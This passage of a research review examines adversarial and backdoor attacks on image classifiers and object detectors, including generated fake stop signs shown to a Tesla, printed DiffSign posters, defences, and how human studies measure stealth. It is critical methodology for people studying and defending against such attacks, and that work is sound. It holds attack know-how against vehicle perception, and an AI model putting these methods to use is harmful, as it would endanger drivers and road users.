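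| Hydrant, DeepFloyd IF | 82% | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| **Hydrant, average** | 81% | 24% | 97% | 55% |

Both averages are in the direction the explanation predicts. The horse test failed because the robustified classifier recognised only 26% of the *plain* horses. Sato and colleagues looked at its training pictures and found that the robustified horses did not look like horses.

The averages also depend heavily on single generators. Most of the stop-sign gap comes from DALL-E 2. For hydrants, the normal classifier lost slightly more points than the robustified one on two of the three generators, so the whole gap in the average comes from DeepFloyd IF.

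A bigger problem is that each column comes from one trained classifier. Sato and colleagues separately tested four ordinary classifiers, including another ResNet-50 that was trained by the same recipe and apparently tested on the same images. It labelled 42% of DALL-E 2's fully altered images "stop sign", compared with 70% for the normal classifier in the table. Its average over the three generators was 63%, almost the same as the robustified classifier's 61%, so the stop-sign result could be ordinary variation between training runs. The hydrant result is stronger, since the other ResNet-50 averaged 66% on fully altered hydrants, far above the robustified classifier's 24%. But the robustified classifier was also worse at recognising plain hydrants, so it may just be a weaker classifier.

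The 92% for DeepFloyd IF's stop signs is awkward for the explanation. This generator supplied the signs that people mostly failed to recognise, and if the robustified classifier relies on features that people can perceive, then those features must still be in the pictures. (It may also have had no better label to choose, as with the other classifiers.)

A robustified classifier probably doesn't rely only on robust features, though. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a classifier they had trained on robustified CIFAR-10 pictures. When each pixel could change by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained classifier. Most of the successful attacks also shifted the answers of models trained the same way from different random starts. Crawford and colleagues take this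 as a sign that the attacks exploited non-robust features rather than the quirks of one model. The classifier had evidently learned these features from data that was supposed to lack them.

The robustified classifier's 61% therefore reflects both kinds of feature, in unknown proportions. Comparing several adversarially trained classifiers with several normal ones on the altered signs would be a better test. Sato and colleagues say that the method was not designed for generated images and that their evidence does not settle the cause.

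### Shared training data and skill with letters

Another possibility is that generators and detectors share quirks because they learned from the same photographs. Large generators may well have been trained on COCO, as the detectors were. Sato and colleagues tested this explanation on three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10. They split each collection in half, trained a diffusion model and a classifier on each half, and compared each classifier's accuracy on images from the two diffusion models.

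Accuracy differed by at most four percentage points. On CIFAR-10, both classifiers did better, by three and four points, on pictures from the diffusion model trained on the same half of the data, so sharing training data may have a small effect. The test makes it unlikely that memorised individual photographs matter much. It can't exclude patterns common to the whole collection, such as how photographers frame a stop sign, because both halves contain them. The generated pictures were also ordinary, unaltered examples of their classes.

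Sato and colleagues also compared how well the generators draw words. They asked each one for pictures of five words, ran text-reading software on the results, and measured how many letters would have to change to give the right word. DeepFloyd IF did best, followed by DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and the older BigSleep. The average rates at which detectors recognized the generators' stop signs follow the same order. Sato and colleagues suggest that a model that can draw intricate lettering may also be better at producing subtle non-robust features.

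That is possible, but a generator that draws letters well probably draws poles, borders and streets well too. The averages also include plain stop signs, which better generators should get right. The order does not hold for the fully altered signs, where hidden features should matter most. Detectors reported 28% of Stable Diffusion 2's images of these signs and only 6% of DALL-E 2's, about the same as for BigSleep.

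### The visible cues that remain

The rival explanation is that detectors respond to features people can easily see. A blue square board with "hello" on it may still stand on a metal pole at a street corner, face the camera, and have a pale border and large capital letters in the middle. In COCO, an object with that combination of features is usually a stop sign, because stop signs are the only road signs with a label.

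The user study can't show which explanation is right. Participants said whether a picture contained a stop sign, and someone can notice the pole, the border and the lettering and still answer "no". Sato and colleagues conflate failing to recognise the object with failing to see the cues when they describe the features as imperceptible.

Other results show that visible content matters a lot. Detectors recognized NDDA-style signs three times as often when the signs kept the word "STOP" as when they lost it, and could detect or miss the same pasted image depending on the street behind it. Neither result rules out an additional hidden signal.

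To separate the two explanations, an experiment could keep the visible content of each image and discard everything else. An illustrator could redraw each altered sign without an image generator, using the same colours, outline, lettering, pole and background. People would confirm that each pair matched, and the detectors would then run on both versions. The illustrator would also redraw some ordinary stop signs, to check whether the detectors do badly on drawings in general.

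Suppose the detectors detect 32% of the original altered signs and nearly all of the redrawn ordinary ones. If they also detect about 30% of the redrawn altered signs, visible cues are enough to explain the response. If they detect only 3%, the response depended on something in the generated pictures that the illustrator did not copy. Removing the pole, border or lettering from the redrawn signs, one at a time, would then show which visible cues matter. This test would complement the control proposed earlier, in which the prompt describes the same board without calling it a stop sign.

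Printing is a rougher test, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel values should work less well after a printer, daylight and a camera have altered it. If the pattern still worked on paper, that would suggest that detectors respond to something coarser, but it would not prove that the feature is robust, because robustness is defined by the *worst* possible change. Non-robust features can evidently withstand a fair amount of random change. In the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, images altered by a standard attack kept their false label 95.1% of the time after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes.

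### Eleven printed images and a Tesla

Sato and colleagues printed 11 generated images on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car's display showed a stop sign for 8 of the 11. They had not adapted the images to the car, so this is decent evidence that a commercial system shares some errors with publicly available detectors.

Sato and colleagues chose the images by how confidently the detectors reported them, giving most weight to YOLOv5, the hardest to fool, so the resulting 73% is not an estimate for NDDA as a whole. Even if the sample had been random, 8 out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. DeepFloyd IF, which produced the headline result of the user study, contributed only one image, which failed.

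Two of the eight successes came from Google Duet with the plain prompt "stop sign". Sato and colleagues say these pictures don't look like stop signs, and if they are right, the car made an error. But the prompt didn't call for removing any features, so the pictures are failed drawings rather than examples of altered prompts. A third success kept the usual red. The study reports no human recognition rates for the 11 prints, so the number of false-object errors among the eight depends on the researchers' own judgement.

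The test also had no control signs, so the car may display a stop sign for almost any board with large lettering. Sato and colleagues argue that the result can't be a coincidence, because the car reported signs that were blue, purple or green, or had the wrong shape. That rules out pure chance, but a car that responds to any large lettering would have reported those signs too. Printed shop signs would have tested this, and printed ordinary stop signs would have shown how often the car recognises a real design on taped paper.

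Sato and colleagues found that the images worked less well at other distances, and concluded that the weakness may not be an immediate threat to fast-moving cars. The test measured what the car displayed, so it is no evidence that the car would have braked.

### What later street tests found

Besides the lower detection rates described earlier, Xing and colleagues found other practical problems with using NDDA's images in street scenes. The detector's confidence in small images varied a lot with their position in the scene, while large images gave steadier results. When the same position was used in different scenes, some images ended up in the sky and others on the front of a building, where a person would find them odd whatever they showed. In a small test with printed images, one chosen for each kind of alteration, detection was markedly lower than for the digital versions.

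Xing and colleagues' own system, MAGIC, uses language models to fit images to a given scene. At a threshold of 0.5, its images triggered the three detectors 84% of the time on average over six scenes, compared with about 44% for NDDA's altered-text signs. In the one scene where they also report results at a threshold of 0.8, MAGIC's rate fell from 81% to 59%. The comparison is uneven because MAGIC checks its images against a detector and tries again if they fail, while NDDA's images were not screened this way.

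The evidence on stealth is weaker still. A language model scored how natural each image's position and size were, from 0 to 1, and MAGIC averaged between 0.89 and 0.99 in the six scenes. But MAGIC also uses this score to decide whether an image is finished, which partly explains the high averages. Xing and colleagues report no human study, so some "successes" could be pictures in which people would also see a stop sign. They show printed examples from several real locations, where detection confidence was generally lower than in the digital tests, but give no overall success rate for the printed images.

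Ma and colleagues tested their attack, DiffSign, much more systematically outdoors. They printed 60-centimetre posters and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. Their success rate is the share of video frames in which the detector reports the target sign:

| Target sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
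| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The overall rate is 83.3%, but the three stop-sign rates average 69%. Frames from one video are nearly identical, so even thousands of them may be weak evidence of how a different poster would do. The stop-sign poster also worked on six other detectors when viewed from straight ahead on a sunny day, at rates from 64% for YOLOv4 to 100% for Faster R-CNN.

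Distance seems to matter most for whether a car would react. In a driving simulator, the car stopped for DiffSign's image in all ten runs but never for NDDA-style images, whether or not they included the word "STOP". Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to DiffSign's longer range, which gives the car time to respond. That explanation fits the Tesla's weaker results at other distances.

They also drove two commercial cars past printed signs, ten times for each set-up, and report 97% success. These tests do not repeat the Tesla experiment, because one of the cars doesn't recognise stop signs and the published tests used a speed limit sign and a "Children Crossing" sign. Commercial systems can keep displaying a sign from memory, so the team took the useful precaution of moving the car away and making sure its memory was clear before each new run. Sato and colleagues describe no such step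 for the Tesla.

In DiffSign's main human study, 121 people identified its images as the target sign in 21% of answers, compared with 90% for ordinary signs. They said the images were likely to appear in daily life in only 41% of answers. If both rates apply to the same images, people judged an image both likely to appear in daily life and not the target sign between 20% and 41% of the time.

None of this shows what makes NDDA's images work. Ma and colleagues optimised DiffSign's images against a detector, so its success rates show what optimisation can achieve, not what a generator adds by default. They say they do not understand why the images transfer so well between detectors.

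### Defences and their cost

Ma and colleagues tested several defences against DiffSign on YOLOv5. Compressing, blurring or adding noise to the camera image stopped some attacks, but only at strengths that also worsened the detector's normal performance. Three other defences detect and remove suspicious regions. The attack still succeeded 83% of the time against NAPGuard, 58% against SAC and 44% against NutNet.

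NutNet reduced false detections the most, but it did so at the expense of missed objects, as the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. A detector that never reported anything would have had even fewer false detections. With NAPGuard, the detector still found 97% of genuine signs, but the attack remained almost as effective.

A fourth defence, ContraNet, checks for a mismatch between what an image appears to show and the label it receives. It caught the DiffSign images without text but missed those with text, even though people might not be able to read the lettering. Ma and colleagues recommend making detectors give more weight to text, and Sato and colleagues similarly suggest checking for the word "stop". This would make detectors respond to stop signs more like the people in both user studies did, but a detector that required the word would miss a real sign with its lettering covered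 by snow.

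## Does it matter what human judges are asked?

The question matters a great deal, because people can recognise what an image shows and still think it looks fake. The NDDA study only asked whether the object was in the picture. Other studies ask which class an image shows, whether it looks natural, or which of two images is real. An image can do well on one of these questions and badly on another:

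| Image labelled "cat" | Which class is this? | Is it natural? | Which of these two is real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crude computer drawing of a cat | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A convincing picture of a dog | Fails | Passes | May pass |
| A photograph of a cat with the wall recoloured | Passes | Passes | May fail beside the original |

Only the class question can establish the correct label. The other two concern stealth.

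### Recognisable images that look fake

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk both the class question and whether the images were real or fake. They made the images with StyleGAN, a generator with two sets of internal settings. "Style" settings control features such as viewpoint, bedroom furniture and colour, while "noise" settings control fine detail. They started from an ordinary generated image and adjusted one set in small steps until a classifier gave the wrong answer. They made 2,400 attacked images with each set, covering ten kinds of scene plus cars and cats.

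For the class question, three workers each chose a label for an image from a list, and the majority vote was used. In the other task, workers judged whether images were real or fake. That task also included 2,400 unaltered StyleGAN images and 2,400 real photographs.

| Images | Majority vote matched the label | Called real |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered generated images | not reported | 74.7% |
| Attacked through noise | 99.7% | 74.3% |
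| Attacked through style | 98.7% | 70.8% |
| Real photographs | not reported | not reported |

The workers' majority vote matched the label for 99.2% of images across both kinds of attack. If workers saw the same attacked images in both tasks, at least a quarter of those images showed the right class but looked fake.

The attack caused very little of that fakeness. Workers already rejected 25.3% of the unaltered images, presumably because StyleGAN leaves visible flaws. These images are the right baseline because they come from the same generator and differ from the attacked ones only in the attack. Using real photographs instead would attribute the generator's flaws to the attack. The noise attack raised the rejection rate by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 2,400 images in each set. The style attack raised it by 3.9 points, which is probably a real but small effect.

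Whether an attacker could pass these images off as photographs is a different question, for which real photographs are the right comparison. Poursaeed and colleagues say their images look indistinguishable from natural ones, but the published figures can't show this because they don't include how often workers judged real photographs to be real. The generated images were about as convincing as the photographs if workers called 75% of the photographs real, but obviously less convincing if they called 95% real.

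The 99.2% figure is good evidence that the labels are right, but it doesn't measure whether a person would find the pictures odd. Choosing a label from a short list is fairly easy, since a bedroom with warped furniture is still a bedroom. The figure also counts majorities of three workers, which can be right even when one worker is wrong. If workers err independently and equally often on every image, each needs to be right only about 95% of the time for 99.2% of the majorities to be correct.

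### Pairs and single images

Bhattad and colleagues tested their recoloured and retextured photographs by showing workers each one beside its original for three seconds. Workers then had up to five minutes to pick the realistic one. Each attack had 600 pairs, at least ten workers judged each pair, and 598 workers took part. The preference score is the number of times workers chose the attacked image divided by the number of times they saw it, so guessing would give 0.5.

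Bhattad and colleagues report average scores of 0.476 for recolouring and 0.433 for new textures, but their detailed results list these as the best scores among four variants of each attack. The actual averages are 0.453 and 0.419. Two older attacks that make only small changes to the pixels scored 0.506 and 0.497.

A rough way to interpret these scores is to suppose that workers spot the attacked image in a share k of trials and guess in the rest. Then

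preference score = (1 − k) / 2.

A score of 0.476 corresponds to spotting the attack about 5% of the time, and 0.433 to about 13%. The texture variant with the lowest score got 0.406, which corresponds to 19%. That variant also fooled a classifier it had not been designed against more often than any other attack in the comparison. A stealth score and a success rate should therefore come from the same variant. Otherwise, an attack can appear to be as stealthy as one variant and as effective as another.

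A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that people can't tell the images apart. The average would also be 0.5 if workers clearly preferred the attacked image in half of the pairs, perhaps because its colours are more pleasant, and clearly rejected it in the other half. Workers also didn't have to name the object, and the scores don't show what they would notice with more than three seconds or whether they would suspect the attacked image without the original beside it.

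Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, asked people to judge images one at a time. Their attack, AdvCam, makes large changes but disguises them as something ordinary, such as stains on a sign. They compared it with a standard attack that changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps, and with conspicuous patches pasted onto the object. The 130 participants saw images in random order and judged each one as "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic", giving 1,953 answers in total.

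| Attack | Images | Called natural and realistic |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCam | 122 | 80.7% |
| Small changes to pixels | 132 | 77.3% |
| Patch | 101 | 19.0% |

People clearly found the patches unnatural. The other two attacks differ by only about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence that AdvCam looks better than small pixel changes. The result does support the more modest claim by Duan and colleagues that AdvCam is about as stealthy as those changes.

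Duan and colleagues don't mention showing participants any unaltered photographs, so we don't know how much less natural either attack made the images look. Participants might have called 80% of unaltered photographs natural, or 98%. Seeing the patches may also have made everything else look more natural by contrast. The three sets also don't contain attacks on exactly the same photographs, because the researchers started with 150 photographs and removed the attacks that failed to fool the classifier.

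"Natural" is also a weaker standard than "unaltered". People may notice a stain on a stop sign and still find the picture natural, because real signs get dirty. In one example, flowers added to the background made a classifier label a spaniel "bearskin", though a viewer could see every flower and have no reason to think the picture unnatural.

The 80.7% for AdvCam and the 0.476 for recolouring are not directly comparable, because a perfect imitation of a photograph would score 0.5 in a pair test but the same as real photographs in a single-image test.

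### A plausible input can still have the wrong label

Software testers have had to separate these questions because their programs generate test images automatically. The programs start with an image that a classifier labels correctly and alter it until the classifier's label changes, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked that assumption. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the classifier's domain, so any readable digit is valid for a digit classifier. Label preservation also requires that the image still show its *original* class, and it corresponds to label validity as used earlier. They also distinguish validity from realism, since a digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

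They tested five generators on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and ImageNet pictures. Every digit image started as a 5, and every ImageNet picture started as a pizza. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit task, and four of them produced 20 pizza images each. Two of the 220 workers judged each image. For digits, workers could choose any of the ten classes or say the picture was not a digit of the right kind.

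A generator called Sinvad gave the sharpest contrast. Of its 100 altered house numbers, the two workers agreed about the validity of 74, and they called 67 of those valid. That is a validity rate of 90%. But only 9% of the valid images, or about six, still showed a 5. In most of the others, the classifier had stopped answering "5" when the picture had stopped showing one. For a set of images that a classifier supposedly got wrong,

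share of confirmed errors = share valid × share of valid images that keep their label.

For Sinvad this is 67% × 9%, or about 6%. Some of the 26 disputed images may also have been real errors, but a tester who looked only at the 90% figure would badly misjudge the classifier.

People can also judge an image valid when it doesn't resemble the training data. The generator DeepJanus drew black-and-white house numbers that looked unlike the colour photographs in the training set. Two automatic checks based on resemblance accepted at most 1% of them, while people called 61% valid.

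Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used a similar human check in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, published at the ICST software-testing conference in 2025. They compared GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which are simpler generators that compress images and reconstruct them. For each generator and task, they made 100 starting images and kept those the classifier recognised. A search program then altered the generator's internal numbers until the classifier's answer changed. The human check used 364 participants, again with two per image.

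These are the results for the diffusion model when the search began with larger changes:

| Task | Classifier's answer changed | Valid | Valid with label preserved | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

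The teddy bear images scored 94% on validity, but people confirmed only about half of the supposed errors. The choice of question can also change which generator does better. For handwritten digits with the same larger changes, the VAE produced more valid images than the GAN (73 against 67), but fewer that kept their label (36 against 42). These differences are small, so the reversal could be due to chance.

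The two studies' validity rates are not directly comparable because the studies treat disagreement differently. Riccio and Tonella drop disputed images before calculating the rate. Maryam and colleagues keep them in the total, so a disputed image lowers the rate as much as an invalid one does. With the second method, the same answers would give Sinvad a rate of 67% for house numbers instead of 90%.

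Some comparisons of generators skip the human check. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) scores four generators on defects found, attack success, computed visual similarity and the size of the change. None of these measures directly shows whether the original label is still correct.

### When the wrong answer becomes right

An attacker can also succeed by putting the target class, the one they want the classifier to report, into the picture. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) observed in *NatADiff* that classifiers often fail on photographs containing features of another class. They therefore steer Stable Diffusion towards images that combine the true class with the target class, using prompts such as "banana and burger". A setting μ controls how strongly the combined prompt influences the image.

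As μ rose from 0 to 0.5, the average attack success rate over nine classifiers rose from 52.1% to 69.5%. But Collins and colleagues noticed two problems at high values of μ. Some images showed both objects, and in others the target had completely replaced the original, so "banana" was the correct answer. "Banana" is also defensible when the image shows both, because the classifier can give only one answer. Some of the 17-point gain may therefore be correct answers counted as errors.

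They chose a cautious μ of 0.2, where manual inspection had not found these problems and the success rate was 56.8%. They then showed 22 people 60 randomly selected images made at this setting, limited to 148 easily recognised classes. Participants reported the true class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%, so even the cautious setting sometimes changed the label. If all the images that participants assigned to the target class had counted as successful attacks, removing them would lower the success rate from 56.8% to about 50%.

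The 91% probably shows that most images kept their true class, but it can't show how many also contained the target. Collins and colleagues report no "both" answer. Somebody who saw a burger beside a banana may simply have answered "burger", and the image would then have counted as a clean success. Two separate questions would avoid this:

| | Target class is visible | Target class is not visible |
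|---|---|---|
| **True class is visible** | Either label is defensible | "Target" is an error |
| **True class is not visible** | "Target" is correct | "Target" is an error, but the image has lost its label |

The same problem can arise without a combined prompt. Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female. They noticed that the attack sometimes removed a man's beard or made a woman's face more masculine, which makes the face look more like the wrong label the attack is meant to produce. Their human study covered only the scenes, cars and cats, so it doesn't show how often people would still give the faces their original labels.

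### What a study should report

The studies differ enough in design that a percentage means little without details of how it was measured. The table lists the number of judges in the whole study unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Answers offered | Benign images with a reported result | Judges | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues, class | List of labels | None | 3 per image | 4,800 |
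| Poursaeed and colleagues, realism | Real or fake | Unaltered generated images | Not reported | 4,800 |
| Bhattad and colleagues | One image of a pair | Original photographs | 598 | 600 pairs per attack |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural and realistic, or not | None | 130 | 355 |
| Riccio and Tonella | A class, or invalid | None | 220 | 1,080 |
| Maryam and colleagues | A class, or invalid | None | 364 | 1,819 |
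| Collins and colleagues | True class, target class or neither | None | 22 | 60 |

A report should give the exact wording of the question, because judges may answer differently when asked whether an image is "real", "natural" or "unaltered". It should also list every response option, including "both", "neither" or "I can't tell" if judges could choose them. If the only options are the true class and the target class, a judge who sees a third object has to give a misleading answer.

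Viewing time matters most for subtle changes. Of the studies in the table, only Bhattad and colleagues report a limit on how long the images stayed on screen. A study without a limit could still report how long people typically looked.

Researchers should ask judges the same question about the benign images as about the attacked images, in the same session. Comparing responses to the attacked images with responses to their unaltered versions shows what the attack changed. Researchers who claim that generated images pass for photographs also need to show judges real photographs and publish the results for those photographs.

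A study should report the number of judges and the number of images separately, because extra judges can't make up for too few images. It should also report the number of answers per image and the rule for settling disagreements. It would also help to ask people both the class question and the naturalness question about the same images, and to publish the answers for each image. Then anyone could count the images that show the right class, look natural and still fool the model.

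## How do reference images and suspicion change what people notice?

Reference images help people tell altered images from ordinary ones. Suspicion makes people flag more images of both kinds, so they can catch more attacks without getting better at telling the two apart. The clearest evidence comes from a study that showed people the same attacks with different things to compare them with.

### The same attacks with three kinds of reference

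In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 20 published attacks on six datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and three collections of digits. Half of the attacks alter an image to fool an ordinary classifier. The other half are backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the classifier beforehand so that a trigger, such as a small black-and-white square, produces a wrong answer.

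The team collected 1,526 responses containing 30,369 judgements. Each questionnaire had 20 items and came in one of three versions. In the first, judges saw the original beside the altered image and said whether the two looked identical. In the second, they saw three ordinary images from the same dataset, then marked each new image as benign or suspicious. In the third, they marked images as benign or suspicious without seeing any reference images.

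| What judges could compare with | Attacked images flagged | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Three sample images | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Judges did best when they could see the original, and they took a median of only 91 seconds to judge 20 pairs. Judges with no reference caught more attacks than judges with samples, although Liu and colleagues had expected the no-reference group to do worst. They conclude that people who don't know the dataset are not especially likely to miss attacks, but note that these judges also wrongly flagged more benign images.

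### Separating ability from suspicion

Signal detection theory deals with exactly this problem. It assumes that every image gives the judge some impression of oddness, and that the judge says "suspicious" when the impression passes a personal cut-off. Attacked images seem odder on average, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the cut-off catches more attacks and also produces more false alarms. The ability to tell the groups apart is the distance between their averages, called d′:

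d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of attacked images that judges flag. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge who flags attacked and unattacked images equally often has a d′ of zero, no matter how many attacks the judge catches.

For the two versions that asked about single images:

- with samples, d′ = z(0.622) − z(0.125) = 0.31 + 1.15 = 1.46
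- without references, d′ = z(0.679) − z(0.237) = 0.46 + 0.72 = 1.18

A second number, the criterion, measures where the cut-off lies:

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A lower c means more readiness to say "suspicious", and c was 0.42 for judges with reference samples and 0.13 for judges without them. The judges without samples caught more attacks because they suspected more, but as measured by d′ they were worse at telling attacks from benign images. If the judges with samples had been suspicious enough to flag 23.7% of benign images, their d′ implies they would have caught about 77% of the attacks.

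Results for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, show the effect of suspicion almost in isolation. Judges flagged 17.8% of WaNet images when they had samples and 32.6% when they did not. Their ability to spot the warping hardly changed, with a d′ of about 0.23 with samples and 0.27 without, calculated using the overall false-alarm rates.

Suppose somebody is checking a collection of 10,000 images, 100 of which have been attacked. At these rates, a judge with reference images would catch 62 of the attacked images and wrongly flag about 1,230 clean ones. A judge without reference images would catch 68 but wrongly flag about 2,350.

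All these calculations pool rates across judges, attacks and datasets, which can distort d′. For example, a very suspicious judge with 97.7% hits and 50% false alarms has a d′ of 2, as does a very cautious judge with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms, but their pooled rates give a d′ of only 1.3. If suspicion varied more among judges without references, their pooled d′ would fall even if nobody saw any worse. The figures therefore give no sign that these judges saw better, but pooling weakens the evidence that they saw worse. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) describes the usual remedy of calculating each person's rates first and averaging afterwards.

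### A photo filter that only the original gives away

One backdoor attack uses an Instagram-style filter called Nashville as its trigger. Judges noticed it in 98.6% of side-by-side pairs, but in only 33% to 39% of cases when they didn't have the original. The filter changes the colours of the whole picture, which is easy to see beside the unfiltered version, but on its own the picture looks like an ordinary filtered photograph.

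Whether this attack is stealthy therefore depends on what the judge can compare the images with. A dataset's owner, who can check every picture against the original, would find the filtered images at once, but someone who downloaded the dataset would probably miss most of them. Conspicuous patches are noticed either way. Judges flagged one square patch about 99% of the time in all three versions.

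People can miss an attack even when they see the original image beside the altered one. Judges detected Carlini and Wagner's attack, which makes very small pixel changes, in only 23.3% of side-by-side pairs. *IAP* (2025) tested a patch designed to be invisible on 28 judges, all with a background in machine learning. They picked out the patched image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a rival attack. However, they could also answer that both images looked clean, even if they had a faint hunch, so the 4.2% partly reflects caution. If they had been forced to pick one image, guessing alone would have scored about 50%.

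Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used a forced choice between two images, one of them fake, so that a general readiness to say "fake" couldn't affect the result.

### Image size and content

The dataset also made a large difference to what people noticed. Small patches were harder to see in ImageNet's larger photographs. A patch of four by four pixels covers 1.6% of an image of 32 by 32 pixels, but only 0.03% of one of 224 by 224. Noise was harder to see in complicated scenes, and most attacks stood out against the plain backgrounds of computer-made digits.

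Some of this may come from how Liu and colleagues displayed the images. They enlarged the small ones to four times their original size and shrank the ImageNet photographs slightly. Enlargement makes blur and stray pixels easier to see, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of an image's content and its resolution.

False alarms varied even more. Judges wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of benign ImageNet photographs in every version. For MNIST-M, which puts handwritten digits on patches of coloured photographs, they flagged 30.3% of benign images with samples and 48.8% without. Even unattacked MNIST-M images look strange, and judges learned some of that strangeness from three samples. But false alarms also rose on the other five datasets combined, from about 9% with samples to 19% without, if each dataset supplied an equal share of the benign images.

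### Who was looking

Liu and colleagues chose senior and graduate computer-science students at their own institutions as judges, to stand in for the system administrators and machine-learning users who might inspect a dataset. That choice is sensible for an audit, but the students' judgments are a poor guide to what a driver would notice about a road sign, because drivers are attending to other things and nobody has asked them to look for tampering.

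The team had first planned to use Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tested the side-by-side version there with 200 questionnaires at $0.50 each, accepting only workers with approval rates above 95%. Each questionnaire included four control pairs, two of identical images and two of completely different ones. Workers called about half of both kinds different, a d′ of zero on a task anyone paying attention could do, so the researchers stopped using the platform. Without the control pairs, they might have reported that people miss half of all attacks.

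Careful screening can make an online study reliable, but it also changes who is in it. Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 people through Prolific and kept 346. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The second test removes people who didn't understand the task, and probably also some who are bad at noticing edits. An attack will therefore look less stealthy to the remaining participants than it would to the general public.

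Even attentive judges differ in skill. Gray and colleagues compared ordinary people with "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. Without training, the super-recognisers caught 41% of generated faces shown one at a time, while two control groups caught 30% and 31%.

### When there is no original

Researchers can't run the side-by-side test on a fully generated image because it has no original to compare against. They can still show judges sample images, but they must choose which kind. People shown photographs of stop signs may flag every generated sign because it looks generated, while people shown signs generated from the plain prompt "stop sign" are more likely to react to what the attack changed. The NDDA participants had a kind of reference, because they saw the real photographs first.

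Measuring the false-alarm rate also requires benign generated images, which the StyleGAN study discussed earlier included. Its false-alarm rate of 25.3% and hit rate of 29.2% for the style attack give a d′ of about 0.12, so the attack added very little for people to notice.

Whether people can tell generated images from photographs depends heavily on the images. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, had ChatGPT make invented faces that matched real photographs in background, lighting and the person's general appearance. They showed 110 people one face at a time and asked whether it was real or computer-generated. The average d′ was −0.50, meaning that people called the photographs fake more often than the generated faces. Yet *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated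 portraits* reports a pooled d′ of 2.41 for people in their twenties judging real and generated portraits. Both groups knew that some of the faces were fake, so being warned can't account for the gap.

These results also become outdated quickly. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection a moving target because both the generators and people's experience of them keep changing. It dates its images to July 2025 and its participants' answers to late 2025 and early 2026. It would be useful for other studies of stealth to report these dates too.

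### Subtle attacks make people doubt ordinary images

Attacked images can change how people judge the untouched photographs shown with them. Fazlija and colleagues showed each person 50 untouched photographs mixed with 50 images from one of six attacks, and asked for ratings from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The photographs always came from the same pool, but their average rating was between 0.92 and 1.03 alongside the four more obvious attacks, and 0.72 and 0.59 alongside the two whose images made people less certain. People in those two experiments also took about 23 minutes instead of the usual 18 or 19.

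This shift is larger than the 0.2-point difference that the study allows between attacked and untouched images, so borrowing a baseline from another experiment could change the verdict on an attack that was close to passing. None of the six attacks was that close. Even for the best one, untouched photographs scored 1.1 points higher than attacked images.

The same thing seems to have happened in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which tests an attack on models that take images and text. Judges knew to look for altered images, and half of the 50 they saw were altered. They flagged 42% of the altered images when each pixel could change by up to 16 brightness steps, and 27.4% when the limit was 8. At the lower limit, they also made more mistakes on the clean images.

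The paper's other human test is harder to interpret. Judges were told that exactly half of 40 images were altered and had to select the 20 most suspicious. All 40 actually came from attacks, ten from each of four methods, so the four detection rates had to average 50%. Judges selected about 30% of the images from the new attack and about the same share from its predecessor, compared with 54% and 84% for the other two methods. These rates rank the methods but don't show how many people would notice any of them in an ordinary collection.

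### With and without a warning

All three versions of *Hide and Seek* asked people to look for a problem. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) also tested people who had no warning. One group watched five genuine videos of the actor Tom Cruise, and another watched four of these and a deepfake, a video altered by AI. Both groups were then asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. The deepfake did not increase the share who said yes, which was 34.1% in the group that saw only genuine videos and 32.9% in the group that saw the deepfake.

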